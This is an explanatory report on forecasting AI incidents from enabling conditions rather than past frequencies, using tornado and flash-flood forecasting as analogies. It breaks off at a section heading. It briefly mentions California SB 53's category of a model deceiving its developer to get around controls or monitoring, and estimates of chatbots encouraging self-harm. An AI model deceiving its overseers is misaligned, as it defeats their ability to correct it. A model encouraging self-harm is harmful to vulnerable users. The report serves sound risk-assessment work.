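# Forecasting AI incidents from enabling conditions instead of past frequencies

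## Two ways to estimate the chance of an AI incident

Analysts can estimate the chance of a serious artificial intelligence (AI) accident from how often such accidents have happened, or from whether the conditions that make them possible are present together. The two estimates can differ greatly. American weather forecasters use both methods for tornadoes, where the difference is easiest to see.

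*Assessing the U.S. Temperature and Precipitation Analysis in 2025*, a review by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), gives a preliminary count of 1,559 tornadoes in the United States in 2025, or 127% of the 1991–2020 average. (NOAA explains that final counts are usually lower because people report the same tornado twice or mistake something else for one.) The average is therefore roughly 1,230 tornadoes a year, or a little over three a day. That number is very useful to an insurer but almost useless to a school principal in Oklahoma who has to decide at noon whether to cancel an evening game.

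The principal needs a tornado watch. The Storm Prediction Center, a branch of the National Weather Service, issues watches for areas where it expects severe storms over the next several hours. A typical watch covers about 25,000 square miles, according to the center's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The center can issue a watch before any tornado exists, because its forecasters look for an overlap of moisture, instability, lift and wind shear (a change of wind with height). The center's *Online Tornado FAQ* lists these as the four ingredients of tornadic storms.

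Besides watches, forecasters issue outlooks and warnings. An outlook gives the chance of severe weather within about 25 miles of any point in a region, hours to days ahead. A watch means conditions favour severe weather in the next few hours. A local weather office issues a warning when severe weather is already happening or the office expects it within the hour.

Suppose a hospital is about to let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software, change patients' medication orders. A board member asks how likely a serious accident is in the next three months. One way to estimate this is to look up how many harmful events such agents have caused elsewhere, and over how much use. Another is to examine what the agent can do at this hospital, which systems it can reach, and who would notice a wrong order before a nurse acted on it. Either way, the board has to define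 what it means by an accident, and the main definitions differ.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms from AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system played a part. The editors record public allegations without ruling on them. More importantly for this report, the definition includes near harms, so an event can count as an incident even if it hurt nobody.

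The guide counts an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. The event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is part of the system. A danger that has not yet produced any event goes into the database as an "issue".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines "incident" more narrowly. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits the term to events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Anything that "could plausibly lead" to such harm, including a near miss, is a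 hazard. Under the OECD's definitions, the robot that the worker stopped is therefore a hazard, although the database counts it as an incident.

The European Union's AI Act defines only a "serious incident". An incident or malfunction qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
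- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act does not define the word "incident" on its own or attach a reporting duty to it. The guidance interprets "indirectly" fairly broadly. Harm to a patient counts if an AI system misreads a scan and a physician then chooses the wrong treatment, although the robot's near miss does not count.

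California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most powerful AI models, lists four types of "critical safety incident". Three require harm, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025): tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The other type requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, amendments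 had narrowed some categories to events that actually result in harm.

| Source of the definition | Term | Must harm have occurred? | Where a near miss belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident | No | Incident |
| OECD | Incident | Yes | Hazard |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Yes, though a breach of fundamental-rights law is enough | Outside the definition |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Outside, with the same exception |

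*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds the same split across the field, with most policy definitions requiring realised harm and broader ones including events that only might have caused it. The paper adds that New York has adopted California's definition for its own law.

The number of past incidents depends on whether near misses count. An early classification in the AI Incident Database sorted 100 of its incidents by whether harm had occurred. It found harm in 41 cases and near misses in 15, and the other 44 were unclear. A forecaster who counts only actual harm would therefore start from between 41 and 85 incidents, while one who also counts near misses would start from all 100.

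For forecasting, it is safest to define an incident as an event in which an AI system causes harm, and a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. A serious incident is one that involves death, major injury, large economic loss, disruption of critical infrastructure or loss of control over a system. Near misses don't belong in a count of harms, but each is evidence that the conditions for harm were in place.

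### Base rates, exposure, conditions and triggers

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened per unit of time or use. The unit matters because a raw count depends on both how dangerous an activity is and how much of it there is. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could occur, such as miles driven by autonomous cars or hours worked by AI agents. If incidents double in a year in which agent hours quadruple, the rate per hour halves.

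Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare disease in a city and a village. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies their solution to AI, using a statistical model with an "exposure offset", a term that scales the expected number of cases to the amount of exposure. The paper also cautions that counts from the AI Incident Database reflect reporting patterns, not the true rate of incidents.

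An enabling condition is a circumstance that makes an incident possible or more likely. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the closest equivalent in the incident reporting literature, a chain that starts with a hazard, which they define as a condition of the system itself. When the system meets an outside environment, the hazard becomes a "situation", a prerequisite for an incident. The situation may then lead to a near miss or a harm, both of which Wei and Heim count as incidents. Enabling conditions cover the early part of this chain, the state of the system and its surroundings before an incident.

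There are four natural candidates for the conditions that enable an AI incident. Capability is what the system can do at its best, such as finding a flaw in a computer network. Access is what the system can reach, such as files, accounts, money and machinery. Autonomy is how far the system can proceed without a person approving its steps. Weak oversight means that no person or monitor can notice a bad action and stop it in time.

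SB 53 already uses some of these conditions to define catastrophic risk. Its definition includes expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, which is a matter of capability, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight". But a legal definition gives no evidence of whether, or how much, a condition raises the rate of incidents, and the conditions are also hard to measure.

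A trigger is the event that turns favourable conditions into an actual storm or incident. For the hospital's agent, it might be an ambiguous note in a patient's file or a software update that swaps two units of measurement. Usually nobody can foresee the trigger. The Storm Prediction Center says that scientists do not understand well how thunderstorms start, and that weather observations are too widely spaced to catch all the important small-scale features. Forecasters still issue around 1,000 watches a year. A watch covers an area and a span of hours, so they don't need to know which cloud will turn into the storm.

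### How the two estimates fit together

One line of probability theory connects the two methods:

P(event) = P(conditions) × P(event | conditions) + P(no conditions) × P(event | no conditions)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the overall chance of an event, which is what a base rate estimates. The right side splits that chance into the case where all the conditions are present and the case where at least one is missing. The identity holds for any event and any set of conditions, so it is not evidence that a particular set is a good one. If the event is equally likely with and without the conditions, both conditional probabilities equal the base rate, and checking the conditions does not improve the estimate.

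We return to the hospital example, now with invented numbers. Many hospitals use the same kind of agent, and the event is at least one serious incident at a given hospital in a given quarter.

- All four conditions are present at 5% of hospitals.
- Where they are present, the chance of a serious incident is 2%.
- Where at least one is missing, the chance is 0.02%.

Then

P(event) = 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.0002 = 0.00100 + 0.00019 = 0.00119

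or about 0.12%, one hospital in 840 per quarter. An analyst with good records could get that figure by counting, without ever having heard of the conditions. It is correct on average, and it is a poor guide to any particular hospital. Where all four conditions hold, the true risk is about 17 times higher. Where one is missing, it is about a sixth of the average.

The two estimates move further apart when conditions change. Suppose the vendor starts shipping the agent with permission to change orders switched on by default, and the share of hospitals with all four conditions rises from 5% to 30%. The same calculation now gives 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.0002 = 0.00614, or about 0.61%, which is about five times the earlier estimate. The estimate from last quarter's count is still 0.12%, and it will stay there until enough patients have been harmed to change it. The main advantage of forecasting from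 conditions is that the estimate can rise before the number of incidents does.

It all depends on the 2%, though, and the 2% has to come from somewhere.

### Where the conditional probability comes from

For storms, much of it comes from counting. The Storm Prediction Center's *Some SPC Watch Statistics* covers twenty years of watches, from 1980 to 1999. At least one tornado occurred in 56.1% of tornado watches, and in 22.7% of severe thunderstorm watches, which forecasters issue when they expect mainly hail and wind. These are base rates too. The forecasters have just counted within a narrower class of cases, the afternoons on which someone judged the conditions to be right. (Strictly, 56.1% is the chance of a tornado given a watch, so it reflects the forecasters' judgement as well as the state of the air.)

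The average number of events is not enough to calculate the chance of at least one. In the same table, tornado watches contained an average of 2.2 tornadoes each. If tornadoes were scattered among watches independently at that rate, about 89% of watches would have had at least one. The actual share is much lower because tornadoes cluster, with many on a few days and none on many others.

Nobody has twenty years of AI watches to count, so the conditional probability has to come from theory or judgement. A forecaster could work through the steps by which an agent's error reaches a patient and estimate how often each safeguard fails, or ask people who know the systems. Either method can be badly wrong, and the result is sensitive to the error. If the true probability in the hospital example is 0.5% instead of 2%, the estimate after the vendor's change drops from 0.61% to a much less alarming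 0.16%.

The base rate can reveal some of these errors. Before the change, the overall rate at the hospitals was 0.12%, and 5% of hospitals had all the conditions. Even if every incident happened at those hospitals, the chance of an incident given the conditions could not be higher than 0.00119 / 0.05, or about 2.4%. An expert estimate of 10% would contradict the record, though it may still be right if most incidents go unreported or the conditions are rarer than people think.

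Counting past incidents also depends on judging their enabling conditions, because an analyst must first decide which incidents are of the same kind as the one in question, and that depends on what made them happen. *RiskLens* (2026), a study of how people use past AI incidents to assess new products, found that participants considered the safeguards, the people affected and the setting before they accepted an old case as relevant. In the study's words, the test is "which circumstances enabled this failure, are those circumstances present here". A base rate from chatbots that could only produce text is of little use for estimating the risk from an agent that can change a prescription, unless the harm came about in a way that both share.

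So the two methods differ mainly in what the analyst chooses to observe. Storm forecasters choose between them based on how far ahead they are forecasting. A day or two ahead, they look for the ingredients for a tornado. For a particular week next October, those ingredients don't exist yet, and the Storm Prediction Center says a forecast that far ahead is little more than guessing, or relying on how often tornadoes have struck that area at that time of year.

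## What AI incident databases record, and forecasts made from their counts

A base rate needs a record of past events. For AI incidents there are four well-known public records, and nearly everything in them comes from the news.

### How the databases collect their cases

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. Anyone can submit an article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions so far, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most of these contributors submit what they happen to read, although some run searches. The database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 1618 as the newest incident number by the end of July.

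The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is automated. Event Registry, a news platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. About 30 a day end up in the monitor. At the start of December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,565 entries, about twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database.

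Much of that difference has little to do with harm. In spring 2026, 37% of the monitor's entries were hazards, and a warning alone can count as a hazard. Of the nine entries the monitor's page showed for 2 December, six were hazards, and five of those were warnings about AI from officials or public figures, including Elon Musk's statement to interviewers that it could end humanity. The monitor also adds articles to an existing entry for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a new entry. One of the three incidents dated 2 December is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which the company agreed to in 2025.

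The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also accepts submissions from the public. AIAAIC describes it as an independent public-interest initiative. It has the widest scope of the four because it covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. Sidhu and colleagues note that its definition includes events that only might have caused harm.

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by cause and type of harm. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* describes this kind of tool and acknowledges that it still misclassifies some incidents. The tracker is useful for finding similar cases, but it has the same gaps as the database, and its total is not independent evidence.

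### Three reasons for a count to rise

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives the AI Incident Database's count as 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. That is a rise of 55%, and it is tempting to conclude that AI became 55% more dangerous. But a count mixes three quantities, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Written as an equation:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per unit of use × share of harms recorded

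Suppose the share recorded stayed the same. If use doubled in 2025, harm per use fell by 22%. If use grew by only 20%, harm per use rose by about 30%. Now suppose use doubled while the share recorded fell by half. Then harm per use rose by the full 55%. The count is 362 in every case. (Even the 55% is provisional. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database keeps updating its figures for past years.)

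Databases probably record a small share of AI incidents, and that share certainly varies. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and disclose it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If a hospital blames a nurse for an AI agent's mistake, for example, the case is lost at the second filter. If each filter let through 70% of cases, only 12% would pass all six.

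AI incident databases are much more likely to record some kinds of harm than others. If an American chatbot produces something shocking that goes viral and prompts a company statement, the incident will almost certainly be recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may do more damage for years and never appear in a database.

The counts also depend on where editors look. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 concern manipulated media in Kosovo. Atherton, who edits the database, had seen reports about the country's election and then worked backwards through the local press. Atherton cautions against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place.

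On the monitor's page, the OECD says that incidents seem to get more media attention than they used to but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using the share corrects for growth in news about AI, but not for growth in its use. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) likewise presents its 14 themes as patterns of coverage.

### From a count to a rate: chatbots and self-harm

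Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For the hospital in the previous section, the question might be how many of the hospitals that let an agent change medication orders have a serious incident in a given quarter.

The paper's main example concerns chatbot conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of them the AI system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. A search of the OECD monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

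News databases can't show what happens in private conversations, so the researchers built an estimate from company figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published results on how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers used those results to estimate that about 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. They then extended the estimate to all chatbots in the United States.

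| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

There were 1.6 million more bad conversations, even though harm per conversation nearly halved. A regulator who looked only at the total might conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, or might miss the increase by looking only at the rate.

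The estimate is fragile. It applies OpenAI's figures to every competitor, including companion apps popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty in their inputs, use rose and harm per use fell in 58.6% of runs. Harm per use rose in 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% were too close to classify. The researchers rate their confidence as medium.

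They reached no classification for cyberattacks or deepfake scams (which use AI-generated likenesses of real people). Attackers don't publish how often they try, and failed attacks mostly go unreported.

### Checking the news against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars allow a better test because California's collision records don't depend on journalists. Every company that tests autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and its autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these filings with the AI Incident Database month by month.

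The two records hardly agree. The database has zero to four self-driving incidents a month, while the DMV has up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series is 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. In case the news arrives late, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and none of the shifted correlations was statistically significant.

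They also sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowed from the way public health agencies describe epidemics:

1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion, with no effective controls
4. Endemic and unmitigated, a high and stable rate
5. Endemic and mitigated
6. Rare and mitigated

The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

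kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Perfect agreement would give 1. In 54% of the months the database had no self-driving incident at all, although the paper says companies reported at least one collision in every one of them. (The paper's details don't quite fit together. It gives the number of months as 85 but dates that span 74, and elsewhere it gives the monthly range of collisions as starting from zero.)

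Small numbers explain part of the mismatch, because even a random sample of the collisions would fluctuate if it contained only a few each month. But an algorithm that looks for lasting shifts in a series found five in the DMV's record and three in the database's, and only two of them coincided. A forecaster relying on the news record would have missed the shifts of early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023.

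The researchers then divided the database's incidents by miles driven for the four years from December 2020, the period for which they had mileage. The raw count was flat, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, which suggests that the cars were getting safer while driving more. McGregor (2026), a co-author of the paper, draws this conclusion in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a government workshop. The result is weak evidence for the conclusion, though it may well be true. The p-value is 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the true rate had not changed. Dividing by miles also does not correct for the fact that the incidents counted are the ones journalists chose to cover.

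The paper proposes expert judgement as a remedy. The researchers read the incident reports and identified three turning points: Waymo's first reported incident in California in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's exit after a car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Two of these match important shifts in the DMV's record. That is encouraging, but the researchers chose the dates themselves and did not test whether an independent panel would pick the same ones.

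### Deepfakes, where no outside record exists

Nobody has to report deepfakes or knows how many people make them, so the researchers in the same study used substitutes for the DMV's data. Their stand-in for exposure was the number of stars that programmers had given to eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They used the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" to correct for media attention. They then predicted the number of incidents each month with a regression on these two inputs, and ran the algorithm for detecting shifts on the difference between the expected and actual numbers.

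The data cover 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. The adjusted signal shifted upward earlier, in March 2022, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

This did not give anyone almost a year of early warning, because the algorithm placed the break using the whole series, including the surge that followed. The study does not report what the algorithm would have found in spring 2022 using only the data available then, when the turning point would have been much harder to recognise.

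The explanation for the break is also doubtful. The paper links it to the release of Roop and FaceFusion, two face-swapping programs, but both came out in 2023, more than a year after the break. The date of the break is better supported, because it held under changes to the half-life of the stars and to several statistical settings. However, all of those tests used GitHub stars as the measure of exposure. A star only shows that someone bookmarked a project, and stars miss scammers who pay for a ready-made voice-cloning service without using GitHub.

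The researchers conclude that deepfakes moved from dormant to endemic in one step and stayed there, whereas self-driving incidents came in crises that subsided. Uber immediately suspended its autonomous driving after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but no one can recall deepfake software that anonymous users have already copied thousands of times. This contrast is convincing, but it is based more on knowledge of the two industries than on the incident counts for either.

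### Two forecasts from counts

Incident counts can be predictable even if they measure danger poorly. A team at an AI forecasting hackathon trained a model on AI Incident Database data into 2025 and projected that the yearly number of incidents would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030.

The team used Poisson regression, a method for counts of independent events, in which the expected total grows by a constant factor each year. They let the growth rate change in 2021, when incidents began to climb, and gave recent years more weight. Because the data for 2025 were incomplete, they scaled up the count so far using the usual pattern of reporting. They then ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. A second model divided the total among types of risk and predicted the fastest growth in malicious misuse, misinformation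 and system safety failures.

To test the method, the team predicted the incident totals for 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data and compared the results with a naive forecast that extended the recent average. The model did not beat the naive forecast every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents jumped. This is the right kind of test, but three years is a short period, and the team used the same errors to tune the width of the model's forecast range.

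The forecast of a sixfold to elevenfold rise over five years implies growth of about 43% to 62% a year. Growth in 2025 was 55%, within that range, but the model's data already included part of that year, so 2026 is the first real test. Atherton's roundup for last winter ended at incident 1361 in January, and the summer one ended at 1618, so the database gained 257 incidents in six months. At that pace it would gain 514 in a year, 42% more than in 2025 and just below the forecast's lower bound of 43%.

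Take out the 15 Kosovo incidents and growth drops to 34%. Compounded over five years, 42% growth gives a 5.8-fold rise and 34% a 4.3-fold rise. One editor's curiosity about one country's election is enough to make that difference. (The comparison is rough in any case, since some incidents added in 2026 happened years earlier, and editors will keep adding cases from 2026 for years.)

The model has two more weaknesses. It assumes that growth never levels off, but growth presumably must slow once most people who want AI have it. As a Poisson model, it also assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, whereas *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found variances 12 to 14 times the mean for both self-driving cars and deepfakes. Incidents cluster, like the tornadoes in the previous section, and a model that doesn't account for this will usually give ranges that are too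 narrow. Tuning the range to past errors partly corrects this.

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, worked from the OECD's data instead. The monthly number of incidents and hazards rose from about 20 in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. They projected the series to 2030 with exponential smoothing, which extends the recent level and trend and gives the latest months the most weight. The result is three scenarios:

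- With unchecked adoption, more than 2,500 a month by 2030.
- With moderate growth, around 1,000 a month.
- With strong regulation, a decline after 2025, possibly to below the level at the time of the study.

The middle scenario appears to have arrived four years early. The OECD total rose from about 17,048 in mid-September 2026 to about 19,565 on 2 December, an increase of 2,517 entries in 77 days, or roughly 1,000 a month.

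But the OECD changed its method in November 2024, a month after the study's data end. It replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models and has been reclassifying its earlier entries, so some of the new entries may be old events. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* cites a lower OECD count of 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026, about half the peak under the old method, though this figure may leave out hazards. These numbers cannot show which scenario is coming true.

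Even with a stable method, the scenarios would be hard to prove wrong, because they range from a decline in reports to more than 2,500 a month and have no probabilities attached. But Cebrian and colleagues wanted to know whether regulators could handle all the reports they receive. The number of reports is the right thing to forecast for that purpose, regardless of how well it measures harm.

### What zero past events can show

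For the most serious incidents, the count may be zero. A short calculation shows how much evidence of safety that provides, though some people take it as proof and others as no evidence at all.

Suppose each use of a system has the same unknown chance p of a serious incident, and that uses are independent. The chance of n uses without an incident is then (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

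(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If nothing has gone wrong in n trials and n is large, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per trial is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 200 hospitals have each used the medication agent for three quarters without a serious incident, that makes 600 hospital-quarters, so the upper bound on the incident rate is 3/600, or 0.5% per hospital per quarter. At the invented average from the previous section, 0.12%, a clean record of this length would happen about half the time. The record therefore rules out a product that often causes serious incidents, but it is compatible with the risk the board was worried about.

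The clean record comes mostly from hospitals where an accident was unlikely to begin with, so it is much weaker evidence about the dangerous ones. If all four enabling conditions are present at 5% of hospitals, only 30 of the 600 hospital-quarters come from those hospitals, and the upper bound on the chance of an accident there is about 10%. In the example, that chance was 2%.

The bound weakens further when the system changes. If the vendor replaced the underlying model a month ago and the new version has run for 200 hospital-months, or about 67 hospital-quarters, the upper bound is 4.5%. That is nine times the earlier bound, even though there have been no accidents. The older record still helps if there is good reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe, but that is a judgement about the system that can't be made from the count.

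Rates can change within months. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of bad responses from ChatGPT in conversations about self-harm fell from about 60% in July 2025 to 8% in October. A base rate from the first half of the year would have been more than seven times too high by the autumn. An update that gives an agent new permissions can raise the rate just as quickly.

The bound also assumes that every incident is noticed and that the trials are independent, and both assumptions often fail. If only half of the incidents come to light, the bound doubles. In some months the AI Incident Database had no self-driving incident while companies were reporting collisions to the DMV, so a count of zero can easily mislead. When 200 hospitals run the same software, one faulty update can hit them all on the same morning, so for such failures they are closer to one trial than to 200.

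For rare catastrophes the natural unit is often the year, so the rule has very few observations to use. After three years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the annual chance is 63%, and after ten years it is 26%. (These are exact solutions, since the 3/n shortcut is too crude for such small numbers.) Almost everyone believes the annual chance is far below 63%, but for reasons other than the count.

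### Where base rates work

Base rates are still useful, because with enough exposure they answer questions that theory cannot. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. If a fleet of autonomous cars covers 300 million miles without a death, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. We can do so without understanding the neural network, provided the miles are comparable and the software is reasonably stable.

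Base rates also help correct forecasts built on imagined scenarios. When every step in a frightening chain of events sounds plausible, people easily forget that all the steps have to happen together. A good record of past incidents can show that an expert's estimate is far too high, as in the hospital example.

A forecast of a count can be scored because it gives a number and a date. The hackathon team's projection has faults, but it will be easy to check in 2030. The team also compared its method with a naive alternative, which many AI risk assessments never do. Any forecast from enabling conditions should also have to beat a naive alternative, and the obvious one is the base rate.

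Base rates require complete incident reports and a known amount of use, and California's self-driving cars are currently unusual in having both. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws specifically requiring reports of AI incidents. The EU law sends reports to different authorities and doesn't require them to combine or publish the reports. The two state laws don't require public disclosure either. Figures on use are also missing for most types of AI harm. For serious incidents involving AI agents, the public lacks both a complete count and the total hours of use needed to calculate a rate.

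## How forecasters use ingredients to anticipate severe storms

On the evening of 20 March 1948, a tornado destroyed 117 aircraft at Tinker Air Force Base, near Oklahoma City. Investigators concluded that it "was not forecastable given the present state of the art", as Physics Today's *First tornado forecast* (2016) recounts. According to NOAA, the base's commanding general told the weather officers that this must never happen again without a forecast. A base rate would not have helped them, because the chance that a tornado hits a particular airfield on a particular day is close to zero.

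Two of the officers, Ernest Fawbush and Robert Miller, read what they could find about the weather that comes before tornadoes. On the morning of 25 March, the charts looked much like those of five days earlier. The two men sketched where the main features would be at 6 p.m. and found central Oklahoma in the danger area. At 3 p.m. they issued a tornado forecast for the base, which set off a new plan for moving aircraft into hangars and tying down loose objects. At about 6 p.m. a tornado crossed the base and destroyed 35 aircraft, by the National Weather Service's count. Comparing two tornadoes is not enough to show that the plan reduced the damage.

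Miller often said that the similarity between the two days gave them the courage to issue the forecast. Half a century later, Maddox and Crisp redrew the charts in *The Tinker AFB Tornadoes of March 1948* and found that the two days were similar at ground level but very different higher up. On the morning of the first tornado, the air over Oklahoma City was too dry to produce a storm, and humid air arrived only during the day. On the morning of the second, humid air was already in place, and the air several kilometres up was 5 to 9°C colder, which made the atmosphere much more unstable. Maddox and Crisp suspect that the general, who spent much of the day in the weather station urging the forecasters on, influenced the decision at least as much as the similarity did. They also call it unbelievable luck that the tornado hit the base.

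Fawbush and Miller relied on the second day's resemblance to the first, but the two days were less alike than they thought. The second day was dangerous because it had the ingredients for a tornado outbreak, regardless of how closely it resembled the first.

### Starting from what the event needs

*Flash Flood Forecasting* (Doswell, Brooks and Maddox, 1996) bases the forecast on ingredients, the physical conditions that an event requires. The pattern of highs, lows and fronts on a weather map matters only because it brings the ingredients together. A forecaster who relies on typical patterns will raise a false alarm when a familiar pattern lacks an ingredient, and will miss the event when an unusual pattern brings them all together.

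The method comes down to four steps:

1. Work out from physics what the event needs.
2. Check which of these ingredients are in place now.
3. For each missing one, ask whether some process will supply it while the others remain.
4. Judge how plausible that sequence is, and watch the ingredient most in doubt.

Forecasters do most of their work in the third step, because the ingredients are usually not together yet on the morning of a flash flood. If they were, the flood would be imminent or already under way. Similarly, an officer who relied only on air measurements from the morning of the first Tinker tornado would have ruled out a storm.

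Base rates can still be useful with this method. *Severe Local Storms Forecasting* (Johns and Doswell, 1992) describes how national severe storm forecasters worked at the time. They evaluated the conditions, compared the maps with known patterns, and consulted climatology, the base rate for the place and season.

### The arithmetic of a flash flood

Flash floods are the easiest place to see the method at work, because the ingredients for heavy rain fit into a short formula. The total rain at a point, P, is the average rate of rainfall, R, multiplied by its duration, D:

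P = R × D

Doswell and colleagues call this "almost absurdly simple" and credit it to the meteorologist C. F. Chappell. It becomes useful when a forecaster breaks the rate and the duration into their components.

Rain forms when moist air rises and cools until its water vapour condenses. The rate therefore depends on how fast the air rises, w, and how much vapour it carries, q. In a tall storm about 99% of the vapour condenses, but winds carry some of the droplets away and others evaporate before they reach the ground. The share of the incoming vapour that falls as rain is the precipitation efficiency, E:

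R = E × w × q

The duration is the length of the storm system along its direction of travel, L, divided by its speed, C. Putting everything together gives:

P = E × w × q × L / C

Suppose the air near the base of the clouds rises at an average of 1 metre per second and carries 15 grams of vapour per kilogram. A cubic metre of air at that height weighs about a kilogram, so 15 grams of water pass upward through each square metre every second. A kilogram of water spread over a square metre is 1 millimetre deep, so the inflow equals 0.015 mm of water per second, or 54 mm an hour. If half of it falls as rain, the rainfall rate R is 27 mm an hour.

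Now suppose the system is 60 km long and moves at 30 km an hour. It takes two hours to pass, and 54 mm of rain falls. If it slows to 10 km an hour, it takes six hours and drops 162 mm. The air is the same in both cases, but the slower system could cause a disaster. Slow movement is the main factor in most flash floods, according to Doswell and colleagues.

Two of their cases show how much the mixture of ingredients can vary. In August 1981 a storm northeast of Las Vegas dropped up to 165 mm in about an hour, and the flood killed 500 cattle on one ranch. In October 1986 more than 450 mm fell on Alaska's Kenai Peninsula without any thunderstorms, so a forecaster looking only for violent storms would have missed it. Steady winds pushed moist air up a mountain range at perhaps half a metre per second for two days.

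The formula is nearly true by definition, because E, the efficiency, is the ratio of rain to incoming vapour. Forecasters therefore can't use it to predict anything until they have the values, and some are hard to get. They have to infer efficiency, for example, mainly from the humidity of the surrounding air. The formula does give them a reason to multiply the factors. There is no rain if any factor is zero, and a high value of one can make up for a moderate value of another.

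Heavy rain is only one ingredient of a flood. In September 1989, a storm dropped up to 180 mm of rain on Iowa overnight. Streets and basements flooded, but rural damage was minor because the ground was extremely dry after two years of drought. The same rain on wet ground might have done much more damage.

### Moisture, instability and lift

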